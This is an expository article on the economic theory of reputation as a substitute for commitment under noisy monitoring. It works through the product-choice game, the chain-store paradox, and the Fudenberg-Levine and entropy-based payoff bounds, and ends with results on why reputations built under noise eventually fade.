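# Reputation as a substitute for commitment when behaviour is observed with noise

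## Commitment, reputation and noisy observation

In game theory, a commitment binds a player to a course of action in a way that others can count on before they choose. Commitments are valuable because people respond to what they expect. A restaurant that could prove it will always cook with care could charge more than one that merely promises to. Contracts, deposits and laws provide some such commitments. Where none is available, a player may have to rely on its track record. Diners who know that a restaurant has served good meals for years may expect another one, even though nothing obliges the cook to provide it.

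Economists have formally studied reputation as a substitute for commitment since the 1970s. Their usual model has one long-lived player, who stays in the game and cares about future payoffs, and a succession of short-lived players, each of whom plays once and does what is best for that round given the record so far. Often the short-lived players see only a signal that depends partly on the long-lived player's conduct and partly on luck, which is called imperfect monitoring. People who deal with AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision) can be in the same position, since they may know how an agent's earlier dealings turned out without knowing what it did. Whether such a record can replace a durable commitment is an open question, and economists developed the relevant theory to describe firms and their customers.

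### What a commitment is worth

The running example is the product-choice game, which Mailath (2007) uses to introduce the subject in *Reputation Effects*. A firm chooses high or low effort, and at the same time a customer chooses a high-priced or low-priced product. In each cell below, the first number is the firm's payoff and the second is the customer's.

| | Customer buys high-priced | Customer buys low-priced |
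|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm chooses low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

High effort lowers the firm's payoff by 1 whatever the customer buys. The firm earns 2 instead of 3 if the customer buys the expensive product, and 0 instead of 1 if the customer buys the cheap one, so it chooses low effort. The customer wants the expensive product only if the firm chooses high effort, and buys the cheap one because they expect low effort. Low effort and the cheap product form the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Each side gets 1, although high effort and the expensive product would give the firm 2 and the customer 3.

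Now suppose the firm publicly commits to high effort before the customer chooses. Because the firm can no longer lower its effort, the customer buys the expensive product, and the firm earns 2, twice its equilibrium payoff.

The firm can do better still by committing to a lottery. If it works hard with probability x, the customer expects 3x from the expensive product and 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x from the cheap one, and so prefers the expensive product whenever x exceeds one half. The firm then earns 2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x. At x = 0.51 the payoff is 2.49, and it approaches 2.5 as x falls towards one half. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, give the same figure in a footnote. They write that the firm works with a probability "less than" one half, but this is evidently a slip, because the customer would then buy the cheap product.

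A player's Stackelberg payoff is the most it could earn by committing publicly before the others move. Here, the firm's Stackelberg payoff is 2 if it can commit only to a single action, and nearly 2.5 if it can commit to a lottery over actions.

### Repetition, and what noise costs

Suppose the firm cannot commit but plays the game repeatedly, with a new customer each time. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's, and it is near 1 for a patient firm. Economists multiply the discounted sum of payoffs by (1 − δ) to make it comparable with the payoffs in the table, so a firm that earns 2 every period has a total value of 2.

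If customers can see past effort, they can deter lapses by buying the expensive product as long as the firm has always worked hard, and the cheap one forever after a single lapse. A lapse earns the firm 3 today and 1 in every later period, for a discounted average payoff of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. Working hard in every period gives it 2, so the firm has no reason to lapse once δ reaches one half. But there is also an equilibrium in which customers always expect low effort and the firm always supplies it. Mailath notes that for δ of at least one half, the firm's equilibrium payoff can lie anywhere from 1 to 2.

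Noise makes the policing imperfect. Suppose customers see only whether the outcome was good or bad, such as whether they got a good meal. A good outcome has probability p after high effort and a smaller probability q after low effort. From here on, p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, so a firm that makes a high effort still disappoints one customer in ten, and a firm that makes a low effort satisfies four in ten.

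The payoffs in the table now have to be read as averages over good and bad outcomes, because there would be no noise if a customer could infer effort exactly from her own enjoyment. Cripps and colleagues give formulas for the customer's payoff after each outcome that produce these averages. With the numbers used so far, the expensive product is worth 3.6 to her after a good outcome and −2.4 after a bad one. That averages to 3 when the firm works and 0 when it slacks, as in the table.

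With noise of this kind, and with customers who know exactly what sort of firm they face, the best equilibrium payoff for a patient firm is

2 − (1 − p)/(p − q) = 2 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.8.

The missing 0.2 comes from punishing the firm for bad luck. Slacking saves the firm 1 today, so the expected loss of future business must offset that gain. Since slacking raises the chance of a bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, each bad outcome must cost the firm 2 in future business (0.5 × 2 = 1). A firm that never slacks still has a bad outcome one time in ten, so it loses 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per period on average. Customers cannot compensate the firm later with a bonus for good outcomes, because the firm is already in its best equilibrium.

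Suppose δ = 0.9 and a public random draw after every bad outcome decides whether customers give up on the firm for good. The chance that they do must be about 28 per cent for the firm to keep working hard. The firm then works hard in every period until the draw goes against it, which happens after 36 periods on average, and low effort and a low price follow forever. The arrangement is worth exactly 1.8 to the firm. Customers know throughout that the firm has not been slacking, but they must still give up on it when the draw goes against it, because otherwise the firm would start slacking.

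More patience does not recover the lost 0.2. A patient firm cares more about each future sale, so customers can punish it more mildly, but each bad outcome must still lower its payoff by 2 in today's terms. The loss depends on how well the signal separates hard work from slacking. If p falls to 0.7 while q stays at 0.4, the loss is 0.3/0.3 = 1, and the firm's best equilibrium is no better than the one-shot game. More generally, *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994) showed that a long-run player facing short-run players can generally reach a higher payoff when its actions are observable.

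### Two meanings of reputation

In everyday speech, people would already call the arrangements above reputational. The firm has a good name, keeps it by working hard, and loses it after a lapse or a run of bad luck. Economists sometimes use the word this way too, but Mailath points out that it then just describes one equilibrium among many and adds nothing to the analysis. Customers distrust the firm after a bad outcome because everyone expects them to. In the equilibrium where nobody ever trusts the firm, its past conduct has no effect on what anyone does.

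The other meaning of reputation starts from customers' doubt about the firm's type. They think it very likely that the firm is the normal type, which has the payoffs in the table and maximises its own payoff over time. But they allow some chance, possibly tiny, that it is a commitment type, which chooses high effort in every period regardless of payoffs, perhaps because its technology leaves it no way to cut corners. The firm's reputation is the probability that customers, given the record, assign to its being the commitment type. Past conduct matters to future customers in every equilibrium because it is evidence of the firm's type. Ratings and reviews inform this probability as part of the record, but are distinct from it.

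Whether the doubt is useful depends on which types customers consider possible. If they suspect only that the firm might be a type that always slacks, Mailath notes, the set of equilibria hardly changes. If they give some weight to a type that always works hard, a normal firm can imitate it. Mailath and Samuelson (2015), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, survey the resulting lower bound on the firm's payoff. For a sufficiently patient firm in this example, the bound is close to 2, above the 1.8 benchmark, but noisy observation makes it irrelevant in the long run.

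### Where the idea came from

The idea of reputation as a belief about types came out of a puzzle about price wars. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974, a working paper published in a journal in 1978) describes a chain store facing a series of potential competitors. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) restates the example with its numbers. The chain has a branch in each of twenty towns, and in each town in turn one local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the competitor earns 1 elsewhere. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. Everyone sees all earlier decisions.

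Strict reasoning implies that the chain will share the market in all twenty towns and that every competitor will enter. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share, and the competitor will enter. Nothing that happens in the nineteenth town can change that, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Intuitively, though, the chain should fight early entrants to scare off later ones. In an example worked out by Trockel, it fights the first seven and thereby keeps the next nine out, earning at least 45 in total, against 40 from sharing in every town. Selten accepted the strict reasoning but believed that sensible people would not act on it. He concluded that explaining their behaviour would take a theory of limited rationality.

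An alternative was to keep the players rational but give them less information. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should assign subjective probabilities to every later move in such a game. In 1982, three papers in a single issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* built the players' doubts into the model that economists still use.

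Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the problem to common knowledge. In Selten's game, every competitor knows that sharing is the chain's best reply to entry, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A competitor that had seen the chain fight every earlier entrant would therefore still expect the chain to share the market with it. Milgrom and Roberts instead assumed that competitors see a small chance that the chain follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. A chain that follows such a rule is an early version of the commitment type.

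Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a monopolist can deter entry even if there is only a small chance that it is "strong", meaning that it gains from a fight. An entrant earns 0 by staying out, b if it enters unopposed and b − 1 if the monopolist fights. With b = 1/2, entry is worthwhile only if the chance of a fight is at most one half. A strong monopolist always fights, so if an entrant enters at those odds and meets a fight, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the monopolist is strong. Starting from one in a thousand, ten doublings would push that probability above one, which is impossible, so no more than ten entrants can have any chance of entering, however many there are in all. With more than ten still to come, even a weak monopolist would fight, and entrants stay out. Kreps and Wilson also credit Milgrom with the point that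 deterrence can survive even when every entrant knows that the monopolist is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it.

The third paper extended the idea from threats to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Over a fixed number of rounds, Selten's backward reasoning predicts defection throughout. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, assumed some chance that one player can play only tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game. For example, suppose the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting on a cooperator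 and −1 for cooperating with a defector, and the chance of a tit-for-tat player is one in ten. By their formula, a selfish player whom the other side might take for that type will imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 rounds remain, whether the game lasts a hundred rounds or ten thousand. They acknowledge that their bounds are loose, so the imitation may last longer.

Trockel did not think that this settled Selten's puzzle. He accepted that real markets are full of such doubts, but objected that the 1982 papers had changed the game and left open what fully informed players should do in the original one. The change was essential to the study of reputation, because a player's track record can only be evidence of its type if others are unsure what that type is.

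### One round of updating

In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a monopolist that responds peacefully to entry even once permanently reveals that it is not committed to fighting entry. When outcomes are noisy, no single observation is conclusive, so reputation changes gradually.

Suppose the earlier firm, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, has a reputation of 0.1, meaning a one in ten chance of being the commitment type, and customers expect the normal type to slack this round. A good outcome could come from a commitment type (probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) or a normal type (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36). By Bayes' rule, the firm's reputation after a good outcome is the commitment type's share of the total probability, 0.09/0.45 = 0.2. A bad outcome could also come from a commitment type (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) or a normal type (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54), so the firm's reputation would fall to 0.01/0.55, or about 0.018.

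So a good outcome doubles this firm's reputation and a bad one cuts it by more than four fifths. A good outcome multiplies the odds that the firm is the commitment type by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while a bad one divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so two good outcomes do not quite offset one bad one.

As long as customers expect the normal type to slack, they will buy the expensive product only when the firm's reputation is above one half. Three good outcomes in a row raise a reputation of 0.1 to 0.56. The chance of such a run is 73 per cent for a firm that works hard and 6 per cent for one that slacks.

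All of this depends on what customers expect the normal type to do. The table shows the same calculation, again starting from a reputation of 0.1, under three expectations.

| Customers expect the normal type to choose | Reputation after a good outcome | Reputation after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.200 | 0.018 |
| High effort half the time | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| High effort | 0.100 | 0.100 |

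The bottom row is the awkward case because customers who expect both types to work hard learn nothing about the firm's type from a bad meal, so a normal firm can slack in that round without harming its reputation.

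## Theorems on what a track record is worth to a patient player

When customers expect even a normal firm to work hard, the firm cannot improve its reputation by working hard. But customers who expect hard work also buy the expensive product, so the firm does not need a better reputation in that round. It needs one when customers expect low effort, and then hard work is evidence that they were wrong. Economists have used this observation to calculate a lower bound on a patient firm's payoff in every equilibrium of the repeated game.

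### When customers can see effort

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once and see all earlier moves. They assumed that opponents give some positive probability, however small, to a commitment type that always takes the Stackelberg action, the single action the player would most like to commit to. Under this assumption, they proved a lower bound on the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, which approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the discount factor approaches 1.

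In the product-choice game, the Stackelberg action is high effort and the Stackelberg payoff is 2. Suppose customers assign probability 0.01 to the firm being the commitment type. The normal firm can choose to work hard in every period, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least what this policy would earn. The policy earns 2 in every period except those in which customers buy the cheap product, when it earns 0.

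A customer buys the cheap product only if she thinks the probability of high effort is at most one half. If the firm then works hard, Bayes' rule at least doubles its reputation, because the commitment type always works hard and she expected high effort with probability at most one half. Six doublings take the reputation from 0.01 to 0.64. From then on, the commitment type alone makes the probability of high effort at least 0.64, so every customer buys the expensive product. A firm that always works hard therefore sells the cheap product in at most six periods, and its payoff is at least 2δ⁶, or 1.88 at δ = 0.99. This rules out the equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts the firm and its payoff is 1.

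The worst case of six periods can arise only if the normal firm randomises. Mailath finds that a single period is enough in equilibria where nobody randomises. In the first period where customers expect the normal firm to slack, high effort proves that the firm is the commitment type, and customers trust it from then on. The firm's payoff is then at least 2δ, or 1.98 at δ = 0.99.

Kreps and Wilson had used the same doubling argument to limit the number of entrants who would challenge a monopolist. Levine and Fudenberg showed that it holds for any payoffs when the two sides move simultaneously, even without a known last round, and whatever other odd types the opponents suspect.

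### When customers see only outcomes

If customers see good and bad meals instead of effort, high effort does not always raise the firm's reputation. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, proved that a patient player can still count on nearly its Stackelberg payoff. Mailath outlines the proof, which goes as follows for a firm whose customers get a good outcome with probability 0.9 after high effort and 0.4 after low effort.

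1. The normal firm can imitate the commitment type. If it works hard in every period, it produces good and bad outcomes with the same probabilities as the commitment type would, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least what imitation earns.
2. A customer who buys the cheap product expects something else. She thinks low effort at least as likely as high effort, so she puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.65 or less, when it is really 0.9. If customers keep making this forecast, they keep seeing more good outcomes than they expected.
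3. Customers can be wrong in this way only a limited number of times. For any small probability η there is a number K such that, with probability at least 1 − η, no more than K customers withhold their trust. K depends on the noise and on the firm's initial reputation, but not on the discount factor or on which equilibrium the players are in.
4. A patient firm can afford K bad periods. In the worst case they all come at the beginning and the firm earns 0 in each, so its payoff is at least (1 − η)δᴷ × 2. If K were 1,000 and η were 0.01, a firm with δ = 0.99999 would be sure of 1.96.

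The third step is the hard one, because bad luck can undo a lot of progress. Take the earlier firm with a reputation of 0.1, whose customers expect the normal type to slack. The odds against its being the commitment type are 9 to 1, and they fall to 4 to 1 after a good outcome or rise to 54 to 1 after a bad one. If the firm is working hard, the average of the two is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 54 = 9, so the odds have no tendency to rise. Since they also cannot fall below zero, they must eventually settle down. Either they approach zero, so customers become sure that they face the commitment type, or customers come to expect the same outcomes from both types, so new outcomes no longer affect the odds. In both cases customers forecast good outcomes with a probability close to 0.9.

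This forecast produces trust only if it implies high effort. Fudenberg and Levine therefore require that no two actions, and no two lotteries over actions, produce the same outcome probabilities. With two effort levels and two outcomes, this condition is met if a good outcome is more likely after high effort. With three effort levels, customers must see at least three kinds of outcome, because with only two, medium effort could produce the same probabilities as a lottery between high and low effort.

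When customers know the firm is normal, its best equilibrium payoff is 1.8, because they have to punish it for bad luck. When customers have a small doubt about its type, a patient firm gets nearly 2 even in its worst equilibrium. That figure is a discounted average calculated at the start of the game, so it does not imply that the firm's reputation will last.

### Counting the surprises

The 1992 argument shows that K exists, but a firm deciding whether to invest in a good record would want to know how large it is. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, found explicit limits using relative entropy, a measure from information theory of how far a forecast is from the truth. If outcome x has true probability P(x) and forecast probability Q(x), the relative entropy is

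d(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is zero if the forecast is correct and positive otherwise. It can be read as the forecaster's average surprise in one period, over and above what luck alone would cause.

Mailath and Samuelson present a short version of Gossner's proof. Before the game starts, customers implicitly assign a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. If they give the commitment type a probability of μ = 0.01, the probability they assign to any sequence is at least one hundredth of the probability that the commitment type would produce it. So if the firm always works hard, the true probability of a sequence is at most 100 times the probability customers assigned to it, and the logarithm of this ratio is at most ln 100 = 4.605. This logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for the separate periods, so total expected surprise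 is at most ln(1/μ) over any number of periods and in any equilibrium.

It remains to find how much of this allowance one distrustful customer uses up. She forecasts a good outcome with a probability of at most 0.65 when the truth is 0.9, so her expected surprise is at least

0.9 ln(0.9/0.65) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.35) = 0.2929 − 0.1253 = 0.1676.

An allowance of 4.605 is enough for 4.605/0.1676, or about 27, such periods. The firm loses 2 in each, and each period has a weight of at most 1 − δ in the discounted average, so the total loss is at most about 55 × (1 − δ). The firm is therefore guaranteed at least 1.45 at δ = 0.99 and 1.945 at δ = 0.999.

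The table repeats the calculation for other levels of noise, always with μ = 0.01. Mailath and Samuelson use the probabilities in the third row for their own example. A dash means the formula gives less than 1, which is no use to the firm because it can earn at least 1 by slacking in every period.

| Chance of a good outcome after high / low effort | Least surprise per distrustful period | Most distrustful periods, on average | Minimum payoff at δ = 0.99 | at δ = 0.999 | at δ = 0.9999 |
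|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 (effort observed) | 0.693 | 6.6 | 1.867 | 1.987 | 1.999 |
| 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.168 | 27 | 1.450 | 1.945 | 1.995 |
| 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.057 | 81 | – | 1.837 | 1.984 |
| 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.005 | 904 | – | – | 1.819 |

Noise does not change the payoff that a very patient firm can count on, but it greatly increases the patience required. When the signal is weak, halving the gap between the two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of periods of unrewarded effort. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the firm would need a discount factor of about 0.99997 to guarantee the payoff of 1.945 that it gets with a discount factor of 0.999 and the clearer signal. For a restaurant that serves one customer a day, 904 periods of unrewarded effort last about two and a half years.

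These are worst cases, in which customers always fall just short of indifference. Customers who were nearly certain of low effort would be more surprised by each good meal, by about 0.55 on average, and would use up the allowance in eight or nine periods.

Customers' doubt about the firm's type may also be worth more to the firm when the signal is poor. Mailath and Samuelson note that with probabilities of two thirds and one third, the repeated game has only one equilibrium outcome if customers know the firm is normal. The firm exerts low effort in every period and earns a payoff of 1. A slight chance that the firm is a commitment type raises a patient firm's payoff to nearly 2. With the clearer signal, a firm known to be normal could already earn as much as 1.8 in a favourable equilibrium.

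The counts depend on the logarithm of the initial probability, so they rise slowly as that probability falls. If customers thought the commitment type a hundred times less likely, at one in ten thousand, the count in the second row would only double, to 55. At one in a million, it would be 82.

### The upper limit

The firm would prefer to commit to a lottery that favours high effort only slightly, a commitment worth nearly 2.5. If customers also give some probability to types that follow such lotteries, the minimum payoff of a very patient firm rises towards 2.5. But these types are harder to recognise, because their outcomes look more like those of a firm that customers should not trust.

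A firm that imitates a type that works hard two thirds of the time earns 2.33 per period once customers trust it. But if that type has probability 0.01 and the outcome probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, there could be as many as 289 distrustful periods, more than ten times the figure for a type that always works hard. At δ = 0.999, the resulting minimum payoff is 1.76, below the 1.945 from always working hard. Imitating the type that works hard two thirds of the time gives the higher minimum only when δ exceeds about 0.9994.

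Fudenberg and Levine also found an upper bound on the long-lived player's payoff. As the player becomes more patient, this bound too converges to the most the player could get by committing publicly. This holds for almost any table of payoffs, provided that the outcomes identify the player's conduct. So a normal firm cannot use its reputation to do better than it would with a real commitment.

This follows from the entropy calculation. Customers who think the firm is normal with probability 0.99 predict a normal firm's behaviour very accurately, since their total expected surprise when facing one is at most ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. The firm may fool an occasional customer, but it cannot regularly sell the expensive product while working hard less than half the time, so its average payoff over a long game cannot be noticeably more than 2.5.

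Each customer gets a payoff of 3 from a firm that always works hard, but about 1.5 from one that does so just over half the time. A track record's value to the player who holds it is therefore a poor guide to its value to everyone else.

### When the record does not identify conduct

Levine and Fudenberg warned in 1989 that their result needs changing if the two sides do not move simultaneously, because different strategies may then look the same to opponents. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the problem with a purchase game. The customer first decides whether to buy. If she does not, both sides get 0. If she buys, the firm chooses high effort, which gives each side 1, or low effort, which gives the firm 2 and the customer −1.

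If customers think the firm will probably slack, nobody buys, so the firm cannot show its effort and customers see nothing that could change their minds. Even if they give some probability to a commitment type, and however patient the firm is, there is an equilibrium in which it earns 0 forever. The product-choice game avoids this because its customers always buy something, and even those who choose the cheap product generate a signal of the firm's effort.

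Identification can also fail when good conduct depends on circumstances that outsiders do not see. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, give the example of a player who wants to deter attacks and would ideally commit to fighting if and only if it detects one. Later opponents see how often it has fought but not whether it had detected an attack each time. If it has fought in half of all periods, it may have been responding to attacks or fighting at random, and opponents should hold back only in the first case. The earlier bounds allow for either interpretation, so they imply almost nothing about the player's payoff.

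Luo and Wolitzky showed that opponents can sometimes work out the right interpretation from the player's interests. In their example, the player earns 1 for keeping the peace when it has detected no attack and y when it has detected one. It earns x for fighting when it has detected no attack and 0 when it has detected one. Fighting therefore lowers its payoff by 1 − x without a detected attack and by y with one. If y is smaller than 1 − x, a normal player that means to fight half the time will fight when it detects attacks, because it gives up less payoff to produce the same record. Opponents can then infer when the player fights from how often it fights.

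The value of a reputation can depend heavily on x. Suppose the player's detection is right nine times out of ten. If x and y are both 0.3, a patient player gets a payoff of at least 0.9 in every equilibrium, which is what it would get by committing publicly to its ideal rule. If x is 0.8 and y is still 0.3, fighting lowers the player's payoff by less when there has been no attack than when there has been one. The player's payoff can then be as low as about 0.37 if opponents think a commitment type very unlikely, which is no more than it could get without a reputation.

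Luo and Wolitzky's general condition is that the ideal rule must be the player's only best way to produce that rule's visible pattern of actions. They call such a rule "confound-defeating". Opponents must also consider the ideal type likely enough compared with other committed types that would leave the same record, such as one that fights at random.

### Why believe in commitment types?

All of these guarantees require customers to think that the firm might be a type that ignores its own profit. Customers do not have to find this type likely. The bound depends on the logarithm of the type's probability, so even a very small probability is useful. Customers may also suspect the firm of following stranger rules, such as working hard only in even-numbered periods. Mailath and Samuelson point out that such suspicions do not affect the bound, which depends only on the probability of the type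 that the firm imitates. That type does not have to be irrational, since they describe it equivalently as a player who gets a payoff of 1 from high effort and 0 from low effort, whatever customers do, and who is therefore happy to work hard forever.

In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) questioned whether any reasonable preferences would lead a player to repeat the same lottery in every period, as some commitment types must do if the firm is to be sure of more than 2. He also objected that modellers simply assume how commitment types behave, even though the normal type's behaviour depends heavily on that assumption. His further objection was that the assumed behaviour does not change with the payoffs or the player's patience, whereas a real firm that customers regard as reliable presumably faces temptations too.

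In Pei's model, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, and both get 0 if he does not. A trusted seller earns 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is a cost between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. Every type of seller is therefore tempted to choose low effort, and buyers know this. High effort gives the buyer a benefit b and low effort a loss c. Buyers see whether each past buyer trusted the seller and, if so, whether the seller's effort was high or low. No type is committed to any action, so reputation here is a belief that the seller has a low cost.

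Pei showed that the highest equilibrium payoff for each type of very patient seller is the seller's Stackelberg payoff multiplied by a number below 1. That number depends on the seller's private information only through the lowest cost that buyers consider possible, regardless of how likely they think it is.

For example, let b equal c, so that buyers trust a seller who works hard at least half the time, and suppose the cost is either 0.2 or 0.6. If buyers knew the cost, the seller would get 0.8 or 0.4 in the best equilibrium, because the seller would have to be willing to work hard every time it was trusted. The Stackelberg payoffs are 0.9 and 0.7. The low-cost seller gains nothing from buyers' uncertainty, so it still gets 0.8, and the multiplier must be 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. The high-cost seller can then earn 0.7 × 0.89 = 0.62, over 50% more than the 0.4 it could earn if buyers knew its cost.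 If the lowest possible cost were 0.02, the multiplier would be 0.99, and a seller could earn almost as much through reputation as through commitment.

In the equilibria that Pei constructs, buyers start out trusting the seller and slowly learn its cost. The low-cost seller works hard most of the time but occasionally slacks. A high-cost seller slacks more often and loses some of its reputation each time. Because both types slack, a lapse does not reveal that the seller has a high cost, and a high-cost seller can rebuild its reputation by working hard for a while. While buyers are learning, the seller's reputation depends only on how many times it has worked hard and slacked. At some point the learning stops, and from then on no type of seller profits from the buyers' uncertainty.

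Pei's result is a good answer to the complaint that reputation needs incorruptible types, but it gives the most that a seller can earn, whereas the theorems of 1989 and 1992 give the least. His model also has equilibria in which no buyer ever trusts any seller and every type earns 0. He notes that commitment types would not rule these out, because his buyers, like those in the purchase game, learn nothing about a seller they do not trust. When the two sides move simultaneously, however, commitment types do rule out such outcomes, but types that are merely less tempted do not.

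### Counterparts who also stay in the game

The argument also needs customers who play only once. Such a customer buys the expensive product as soon as she thinks the firm is likely enough to exert high effort. A customer who expects to return may not buy it, even if the firm has convinced her that it will work hard today. She might fear that buying it now will bring her worse treatment later, or expect a reward for holding out.

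The early results for this case were discouraging. In 1993 Klaus Schmidt studied a patient player facing a less patient but long-lived opponent, with all actions observed. He found that the player could be sure only of the payoff from committing to the action that is worst for its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma that action is defection, so the guarantee is no better than what the player could get without a reputation.

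The results are worse still when both players are equally patient. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, summarise what Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas found in 1997 for such players when they see each other's actions. If the players are patient enough, almost any division of payoffs is possible in equilibrium, as long as each side gets at least what it could secure on its own. The possibility that a player is a commitment type does not narrow this range. Later work found exceptions for two kinds of game. In the first, the Stackelberg action is the player's best choice whatever the opponent does. In the second, the opponent's best reply to the Stackelberg action gives the player the most it could hope for and the opponent the least. The product-choice game is of neither kind.

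Part of the difficulty is that the opponent may never find out how the player would respond to moves she does not make. Schmidt constructed an example with a perverse type that acts just like the desirable commitment type as long as play goes as expected, but responds differently if the opponent tries something new. An opponent who suspects this type may never dare to cooperate, in which case she never learns that her suspicion was wrong.

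A little noise removes this obstacle. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (1996), Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues assumed that the patient player cannot see exactly what its opponent does, and that every signal it might receive is possible whatever the opponent does. The patient player will then sometimes mistake one move for another and carry out rewards and punishments that the opponent's actual conduct did not call for. The opponent therefore gets to see all of the patient player's responses and can learn its whole strategy. This holds whether the opponent observes the patient player's actions exactly or with noise, so long as the signals identify them.

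Under these conditions, a sufficiently patient player can count on roughly the payoff it would get by committing to its best strategy for the entire repeated game. This may be more than the ordinary Stackelberg payoff, because the strategy can include rewards and punishments. If the opponent is also patient, but less so, the player gets nearly the highest payoff that leaves the opponent with at least what she could secure on her own.

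Celentani and colleagues work this out for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each side 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Each intended move goes wrong with a small probability ε. The patient player's payoff in every equilibrium is then close to 3/2 − 2ε, or 1.4 if one move in twenty goes wrong. The patient player can get this payoff by alternating between cooperating and defecting while the opponent always cooperates, which leaves the opponent with almost nothing. So a strong reputation need not be a reputation for fairness, and an opponent who cares about the future can be easier to exploit than one who does not, because threats and promises work on her.

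With very little noise, the same calculation for the product-choice game gives the firm a payoff of about 2.67, more than the 2.5 it could get from one-time customers. The firm would work hard only a third of the time, and a returning customer would keep buying the expensive product even though her average payoff would be no more than the 1 she could get from the cheap one.

The result requires the player to be much more patient than its opponent. Celentani and colleagues suggest thinking of one large player that deals with many identical opponents in turn, each of whom sees everything that happens but plays only occasionally. This describes a firm with many regular customers, but not two firms that deal mainly with each other. The required patience also grows as the noise shrinks, because accidental punishments become rarer and the opponent takes longer to learn from them. Celentani and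 colleagues therefore consider their result most relevant when the noise is substantial.

Atakan and Ekmekci dropped the requirement of unequal patience, proving that a patient player can get nearly its highest possible payoff in every equilibrium even if the opponent is just as patient. In their model, the opponent sees the player's actions exactly, while the player sees hers with noise, which may be very slight. For some games, the opponent need only think the player might be a simple commitment type, which takes the same action in every period. For others, she must think it might be a much more complicated type, which reviews her conduct over long stretches and rewards or punishes her accordingly.

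Atakan and Ekmekci's theorems cover only games that meet one of two conditions. Either some fixed action gives the player its highest payoff whenever the opponent replies in her own interest, or the player's favourite outcome leaves the opponent strictly better off than the worst that the player could impose on her. The product-choice game meets neither condition. No fixed effort level earns the firm its highest payoff of 2.67, and the outcome that does leaves the customer with exactly 1, which is what she would get from a firm that always slacked. The theorems therefore give the firm no guarantee against an equally patient customer.

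## Theorems on why a reputation built under noise does not last

The guarantee of nearly 2 does not determine what happens to the firm's reputation over time. In a 2004 paper, Cripps and colleagues proved that customers who see only noisy outcomes eventually learn that a normal firm is normal. This happens in every equilibrium, however patient the firm is and however good its initial reputation.

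### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The firm is either normal or a commitment type that follows the same rule in every period. Everyone sees all past outcomes and purchases. The theorem needs three further assumptions:

- Every outcome is possible whatever the firm does. A firm that works hard sometimes serves a bad meal, and one that slacks sometimes serves a good one.
- Customers who watched for long enough could work out any fixed level of effort from how often each outcome occurs.
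- Customers have only one best reply to the commitment type's behaviour, and that behaviour and reply are not an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

The running example meets all three conditions. A good outcome has probability 0.9 after high effort and 0.4 after low effort. Buying the expensive product is the only best reply to high effort, but a normal firm that sells it prefers low effort.

Under these assumptions, a normal firm's reputation converges to zero with probability one in every Nash equilibrium. Play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which customers know that the firm is normal. Such an equilibrium gives a patient firm a payoff between 1 and 1.8 in this example. Cripps and colleagues also showed, under a technical condition that they suspect is unnecessary, that even a firm patient enough to count on a payoff of nearly 2 at the start can be in an equilibrium where play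 almost certainly settles into the worst outcome, with low effort and the cheap product in every period.

Adding more commitment types does not change the conclusion. Customers eventually rule out every type whose behaviour fits the third assumption. The theorem also extends to types that follow more complicated rules, such as responding to past outcomes, provided a normal firm would always eventually gain by breaking the rule.

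### Why lapses become cheap

The argument is simplest for equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the firm's current reputation. Suppose that in some period customers are sure that even a normal firm will work hard. As noted earlier, a bad meal then does not harm the firm's reputation, so a normal firm has nothing to gain from working hard, and the customers were wrong to be sure. In such an equilibrium, customers must therefore always expect some slacking from a normal firm. Every meal is then evidence of the firm's type, and over time customers become nearly certain which type it is.

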